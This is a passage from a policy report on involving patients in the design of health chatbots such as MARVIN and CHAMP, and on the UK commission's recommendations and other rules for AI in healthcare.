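People diagnosed within the past five years rated MARVIN's acceptability at 26.1, compared with 21.5 among those diagnosed earlier. One man who had been HIV-positive since 2006 said he already knew his medication very well. "Expert" patients have often lived with a disease for years, so they may not be the people who need the chatbot most. A design committee for this kind of tool should include someone recently diagnosed, although that person may be the least ready to join.

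### Too few women, and the wrong platform

Only five of the 28 participants were women, although women made up about 40% of the clinic's patients. The team blames its reliance on referrals from clinics and associations, and possibly the requirement to use Facebook Messenger. The imbalance limits what can be concluded about women from the scores. Interviewees also wanted information on pregnancy and breastfeeding, which the chatbot didn't yet cover, and including more women in the test would probably have made that gap harder to overlook.

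The team had chosen Messenger because many people already knew how to use it. But not having a Facebook account was one of the most common reasons people couldn't join the study, and some participants didn't trust Facebook with their health information. One asked for access through the hospital's website instead.

The team was slow to act on this. The last interviews took place in April 2022. The master protocol, published in February 2024, still required participants in the usability and deployment phases to have a Facebook account, though it mentioned other possible platforms. By August 2025, according to Ma, the developers had built a separate website for MARVIN in response to users' complaints. A platform is hard to change once a chatbot runs on it, so patients needed to be asked about it before any programming began. The first focus groups for a new chatbot could ask people which apps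 they would refuse to use for a conversation about their illness.

### From written answers to a language model

In the master protocol, Ma and colleagues chose not to use LLMs. They admired the technology but worried that it was opaque and could give out unverified health information. Since then, the team has mostly used LLMs to sort messages, which is a good way to start because people still write the replies.

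Villanueva, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐powered preventive intervention for stigma and suicidal ideation in HIV self‐management*, describe a module that uses ChatGPT to sort messages into self-harm, insults and everything else. They tested it on public datasets, conversations with MARVIN's users and artificial messages, then added it to MARVIN.

Ma built another module to detect when people are struggling to take their medicines. It assigns each sentence to one of seven kinds of barrier, such as side effects, money or stigma, or to none, and rates the risk of missed doses. The best models scored 0.85 for barriers and 0.80 for risk on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. They did better than GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. But their scores were lower on the high-risk sentences, which matter most. A model also classified "Are drug holidays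 safe?" as a question about daily habits, apparently because of the word "holiday", although it was about stopping treatment.

Patients helped develop this module's rules for labelling sentences, a deeper influence than their usual say over buttons and wording. A committee of eight, including three people with HIV, developed the rules in three 90-minute workshops, and these covered how many missed doses counted as a high risk. A researcher then used the rules to label thousands of sentences, and the committee later discussed the model's mistakes. Other teams could copy this arrangement, because it uses patients' time for judgements and leaves the repetitive work to salaried staff.

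The module was not yet part of MARVIN in August 2025, because the developers were rebuilding the chatbot around an LLM. In December 2025, Jaiswal and colleagues said the rebuild was still in development. The 2021 ratings are for the scripted version. An LLM might fix two of the main complaints, poor comprehension and too few topics, but it could weaken what people liked most, that experts had checked the answers. The team will need to test the new version for both effects.

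### Four chatbots and their timetables

The master protocol was supposed to make it quicker to adapt MARVIN to other diseases. Progress has been slower than planned.

| Chatbot | Plan in early 2024 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| MARVIN, for people with HIV | Start recruiting for open deployment in mid-2024 | Deployment under way in December 2025, but MARVIN was not in routine clinical use that August |
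| MARVIN-Pharma, for community pharmacists treating people with HIV | Test usability in mid-2024 | Survey of pharmacists' needs published in 2024 |
| MARVINA, for people with breast cancer | Start recruiting for the design phase in early 2024 | Conference papers in 2025 on detecting emotional tone in cancer patients' messages |
| CHAMP, for children's infections | Start recruiting for the design phase in early 2024 | Recruitment began in September 2025 |

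Ma's list of the project's publications, which runs to August 2025, includes no usability results for the last three chatbots. The delays are probably due in part to money, since Ma writes that the project has had limited funding and technical resources. Ma also thanks 68 past and present team members, so the team has changed a lot. Patient partners who stay for years may be the ones who remember why the team made a particular choice. But they also have to stay committed to a tool that may not reach other patients for a long time.

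### What the CHAMP protocol adds

CHAMP is meant to help families decide whether a child with a fever, cough or vomiting can stay at home. Lin, Jaiswal and colleagues' *Coconstructing CHAMP, an Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Pediatric Infectious Symptoms Management*, published in May 2026, is the first detailed plan for a MARVIN chatbot that uses an LLM from the beginning. The main model is GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The chatbot will use RAG to answer only from approved material. When that material doesn't cover a question, it will give a standard reply such as "I don't have information on that topic".

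A supplier can't change a downloadable model without the team's knowledge, and Tessa's history makes that advantage obvious. Jaiswal and colleagues say that discussions about privacy led the team to weigh such models against more powerful commercial ones. Parents should also discuss the standard reply. It prevents invented advice, but a parent whose baby has a worrying symptom needs to know where to get help.

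A committee of 12 to 15 young people, parents, caregivers and other partners will work on CHAMP in six to ten workshops. Lin and colleagues plan to recruit families in six languages instead of two, pay for childcare and transport, and hold separate focus groups with people who have trouble getting online. These plans address some weaknesses of the HIV study. Researchers have already loaded material from two Quebec health-information organisations, so the committee will start by reacting to a draft.

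The committee members will rate the prototype after each workshop, and the research team will use their ratings to decide when CHAMP is usable enough. These ratings may be too high, because people tend to be generous about something they helped to make. The master protocol avoids this problem in later tests by excluding committee members, and CHAMP's later tests should do the same.

One planned exercise is a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a health worker writes the chatbot's replies while users believe a machine is answering. This is a cheap and safe way to try out a tone of voice, but it would mislead the committee members, which is hard to reconcile with the protocol's description of them as "coresearchers". The team could tell them in advance that some sessions will involve a hidden human, or run the test with other families.

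Most of this had not yet happened when Lin and colleagues described the project in December 2025. Eight partners had joined, including five newly recruited parents, and the group had held four introductory meetings. Those meetings contributed to an ethics amendment and to the plan for recruiting in several languages.

### The prompt-a-thon planned for 2026

Jaiswal and colleagues announced a "Health Chatbot Prompt-a-thon" for 2026, organised with MIT Critical Data, a group that runs public events on health data. Between 60 and 80 people, including patients, caregivers, clinicians and engineers, would form teams and write prompts in English and French for questions about children's health. They would see the chatbot's replies immediately and revise their prompts. A jury would then judge the replies on criteria such as clarity, cultural safety and whether a family could act on them.

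There seems to be no published report in English that the event has taken place, and Lin and colleagues don't mention it in the CHAMP protocol. It may have happened without a write-up, or with one only in French.

The idea is still worth copying, because a parent who can change a prompt and see the result learns quickly what a model will and won't do. But a team could meet the membership rule without including a patient. Each team needs at least one "patient or non-academic partner", and Jaiswal and colleagues count healthcare providers and companies as non-academic partners, so a doctor and a company employee would be enough. They also don't say whether patients will sit on the jury.

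The organisers plan to add the best prompts to CHAMP and turn the jury's criteria into automated tests. The tests may be more valuable than the prompts, which might not work as well with the next model. Developers could run the tests after every change to check whether the new version still met standards families had helped set. But a computer can measure reading level far more easily than cultural safety, so people would still have to judge some replies.

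### Evaluating the partnership without a comparison

Evaluating the partnership is a separate objective in the master protocol. After each phase, researchers hold focus groups with the design committee about how members took part and influenced decisions. They also count workshops, attendees and stakeholders' recommendations. For CHAMP, Lin and colleagues also plan to place observers in the workshops, collect written reflections from committee members, conduct interviews and five surveys, and study prototypes and emails.

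This could provide good evidence of influence. If a parent objects to a sentence in March and the sentence is gone in April, the notes and emails can show who asked for the change and whether anyone resisted it. They can also show which requests the team refused, which a count of recommendations would miss. Jaiswal and colleagues consider a decision log essential for any such project, but they quote no entries from MARVIN's log. Publishing entries would let outsiders see how often the team did what patients wanted when researchers disagreed with them.

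But none of the MARVIN studies has a comparison group, so they can't show that the partnership made the chatbots better. A team of pharmacists and engineers working alone might also have thought of the travel advice, or their chatbot might have scored 60 instead of 69.9. In MUHC's *MARVIN*, a news item about the usability study, Ma says that the study "underscores the value of integrating patient perspectives", but it shows only that a chatbot made with patients was fairly usable. The researchers are also evaluating their own partnership, and members who left in frustration may not come to the focus groups. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are reflections on experience, not demonstrated effects.

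The team could test how the committee affects CHAMP's answers without building a second chatbot. Before the workshops, clinicians and engineers could write instructions and sample answers for 50 common questions and put them aside. The committee would then write its own versions. Parents who had worked on neither could read both without knowing which was which, say what they would do for the child in each case, and rate the answers, while independent paediatricians checked them for safety. This wouldn't measure the committee's influence on what CHAMP is for or whether families trust it, but it would be the direct comparison that PreA's developers never made.

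## Britain's commission on the rules for AI in healthcare

A committee like MARVIN's can shape what a chatbot tells parents, but policymakers decide whether the law treats the chatbot as a medical device and what evidence its developers must produce. In Britain, the regulator spent about a year collecting views on how its rules should change.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The recommendations don't bind manufacturers until the government writes them into legislation.

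### Who sat on the commission

The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists 12 members, including practising doctors, professors of machine learning and population health, and a lawyer. It describes none of them as a patient or carer. The closest to either is the deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, a family doctor who is also England's Patient Safety Commissioner.

MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the page that invited evidence, says the commission's experts also come from patient groups and the public. This may refer to its four working groups, but those covered health systems, technology, central government and the devolved governments, and none was specifically for patients. An official who speaks for patients can do a lot for them, but patients with their own seats could also have objected while the members drafted the recommendations, after the evidence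 sessions were over.

The chief executive of the Health Foundation, a health-policy think tank, was also a member, and the foundation ran most of the commission's research on public attitudes. This probably helped the findings reach the other members, but it also meant they were judging evidence from a colleague's organisation.

### How it collected views

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare describes its methods in a research report from the summer of 2026.

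| Method | Who took part | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Call for evidence | 761 responses from individuals and organisations | Online form, open for about six weeks |
| Public deliberation | 75 members of the public | Three workshops, with expert speakers and real examples |
| Focus groups with underserved people | 11 young people, nine unpaid carers, six people with a learning disability | Two-hour online workshops |
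| Professional bodies | 117 people from 31 organisations | Two-hour online discussions |
| Open public meeting | 363 people live | One-hour webinar |
| Industry round table | Eight organisations | Discussion in person |
| Round table on liability | 18 organisations | Discussion of a scenario |
| Surveys | About 10,200 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff | Online questionnaires |

MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and that 78 took part in the deliberation. The surveys alone account for 12,241, so most people probably only answered a questionnaire. About a hundred had time to question experts and change their minds. The largest survey began in July 2025, before the commission existed.

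Anyone could respond to the call for evidence. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports 511 individuals and 238 organisations among respondents who said which they were. Of the individuals, 59% were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals. The ethnic groups it lists and those who preferred not to say make up 99% of individuals, so only about 1% said they belonged to a group it doesn't list, such as Pakistani, Bangladeshi or Caribbean people.

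The organisations ranged from the Patients Association and the mental-health charity Mind to Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The published list doesn't include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although organisations could ask not to be named. If the main model developers didn't respond, that is a significant gap. PreA, AI Consult and Stanford's drafting tool all ran on OpenAI's models, and a hospital can't explain a change in a model's behaviour if only the supplier knows what changed.

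The form asked people whether the current rules were sufficient in five areas, including "post-market surveillance" (monitoring a product after it goes on sale). These questions are hard to answer without knowing the rules, and the people who try are likely to have strong views already. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive.

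People in the deliberation had more help and gave a more qualified answer, asking for close scrutiny of high-risk tools and a quicker route for low-risk ones. The commission's chairs say more generally that views become more nuanced when people consider real examples and trade-offs. This is believable, but different people took part in the two exercises, so discussion may not explain all of the difference.

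The small focus groups discussed an AI scribe, a system for triage and booking, and a diagnostic tool. All three groups wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out where needed. People with a learning disability set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions, and carers asked for a way to stop a system that was causing harm. Focus group participants received a payment, while the commission's members were unpaid.

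### Who answers for an error

Responsibility for mistakes matters to anyone who uses a language model's output. The call for evidence asked people to consider cases where a clinician wrongly overrides an AI tool that is right, and cases where a clinician follows a tool that is wrong.

In each of the main groups, between 77% and 88% thought the existing law on liability was unfit for AI or had gaps. Three quarters of patients and the public chose "unfit", as did about half of professionals and healthcare providers. Industry was less critical, and 62% said the law works in most cases but leaves some uncertainty. Respondents also disagreed about who should be liable. Some chose the clinician who makes the final decision, some the hospital that introduced the tool, and others the manufacturer. Many wanted these parties to share liability.

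Participants at the two round tables examined the problem more closely. Companies at the industry meeting, which the trade body techUK helped to run, worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who take the blame for errors that a system's design helped cause. They preferred clearer guidance to new legislation. Their concern for clinicians may be sincere, but keeping the law as it is would also suit the companies.

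The other meeting, at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, brought together lawyers, medical defence unions, regulators and others. They pointed out that clinicians often have little information about how well a tool performs or what its latest update changed, so they can't easily tell when it is reasonable to rely on it. Contracts and the habit of calling a product a "decision support tool" can both leave clinicians and the NHS with most of the financial risk. Patients may not know that AI influenced their care, which makes it hard to seek compensation.

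The commission concluded that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators should share responsibility, each with distinct duties, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. When a manufacturer sells a tool to a provider, the contract should set out the risk controls each side has promised. The aim is to avoid frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also wants the health department to bring organisations together so that patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

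A clinician might send a drafted reply that contains a mistake, like the needless instruction to fast in the Mayo Clinic's study. Under this approach, the contract could require the supplier to report known errors and announce changes to the language model, and require the hospital to check a sample of replies and give staff enough time to read the drafts. The clinician would still have to read each draft, but would no longer be the only safeguard.

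The conclusion on duties therefore closely follows what respondents and round-table participants said, but the conclusion on liability is much less definite. HTN describes no rule for who compensates a patient when all three parties contributed to an error, and asking organisations to work together on redress doesn't give the patient a claim. The MHRA began further discussions on professional liability in June 2026, and the commission ordered a separate legal analysis.

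It is also hard to tell whose evidence influenced the commission most. Before the recommendations came out, techUK wrote that industry's priorities were "well represented" in the published evidence. Clinicians, companies and many patients all wanted responsibility to be shared, so the commission could agree with all of them on that point. A recommendation that patients wanted and industry opposed would be a better test of patients' influence.

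### Rules that developers need before they build

British law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. A chatbot like PreA, which suggests diagnoses, would probably qualify. Under MHRA guidance on voice tools, as reported by HTN, a product is not a device if it is meant only for transcribing or summarising consultations, drafting letters or suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review. Two tools built on the same language model can therefore need very different evidence.

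A team should find this out at the start, because it affects what they have to test and how long testing takes. A developer that discovers after the design workshops that it needs a clinical study may run out of money, or remove the feature that patients asked for. The commission recommends a clearer definition of a medical device and more predictable ways for developers to talk to regulators early.

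Relying on the intended purpose also gives manufacturers a reason to describe their products modestly. A scribe sold for taking notes can influence diagnoses if doctors start to trust its summaries. Manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of device. The commission found that this limits understanding of the products' risks and benefits, and that some may need more oversight before use.

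Policymakers can test rules as well as products. In the MHRA's AI Airlock, which began in 2024, developers work with regulators on real products in controlled conditions. The programme found that existing risk-management methods don't fully deal with hallucinations, or with models that give different answers to the same question. It also warned that using one AI system to evaluate another can be circular. A regulator with this experience should question evidence like P&P Care's claim of 100% hallucination-free output, which depended on an automated detector.

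### What live use should tell the regulator

In each main group, between 61% and 68% thought the rules on monitoring after launch were insufficient, so companies and patients agreed about this far more than about whether the rules as a whole were too strict. The commission recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices for as long as they are in use, stronger enforcement powers for MHRA, and searchable public information on the safety of particular devices. It also wants a way to authorise planned changes in advance. That would help with the problem Tessa exposed, where evidence about one version was little guide to the next.

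New models could also receive authorisation in stages, which MHRA compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would have to show that it was safe in practice before getting fuller authorisation. L-plates also warn other road users, and the first patients would need a similar warning, so the commission's recommendation to keep people informed about AI in their care is especially important for them.

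People can already report harm to MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, but some healthcare professionals didn't know that it covers AI devices. Companies at the industry round table thought that reports from clinicians were not enough and suggested building logging into the products. Users at the Brussels hospital rarely rated the assistant's answers, which supports the companies' view. If a letter-drafting tool that doesn't count as a device keeps making the same mistake in several hospitals, each may treat it as a local fault unless someone collects the reports. Such reports should also prompt MHRA to reconsider whether these tools should stay outside the device rules.

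The next phase of AI Airlock will focus on monitoring after launch. The MHRA opened applications on the day of the government's response, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### Duties and advice elsewhere

The World Health Organization asks the most of developers, though its 2024 guidance is not binding. The guidance covers large multi-modal models, which can handle several kinds of data such as text and images. It says developers should involve patients, clinicians and other direct and indirect stakeholders from the early stages of design, and let them raise ethical concerns and contribute to the product. It also advises governments to require independent audits after a model's large-scale release.

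The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hears from patients mainly through committees. Its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, whose members include patients and carers, discussed AI devices in October 2020. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which took comments from the public, discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and mental-health devices that use generative AI a year later. The FDA doesn't have to follow either committee's advice.

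The EU's AI Act is binding, but it contains little about participation. It encourages developers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct that promote stakeholders' participation in design. Its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight and monitoring after launch. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. An amendment has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's separate law on medical devices already applies.

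| Source | What it provides for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| British commission | Patient and public engagement, and user-centred design | Recommendations that the government has accepted |
| WHO guidance | Involving stakeholders from the early stages of design | Advice |
| FDA committees | Hearings at which patients and the public comment on AI devices | Advice to the FDA |
| EU codes of conduct | Stakeholders' participation in design | Voluntary |
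| EU high-risk duties | Telling workers before a system is used | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

On Arnstein's ladder, telling workers about a system counts only as informing. The Act comes closer to consultation where it requires public bodies to assess how certain listed systems, including emergency triage, could affect people's rights. Its preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but lets the hospital decide whether to do so. A developer could therefore meet all the EU duties described here without asking a patient what the tool should do.
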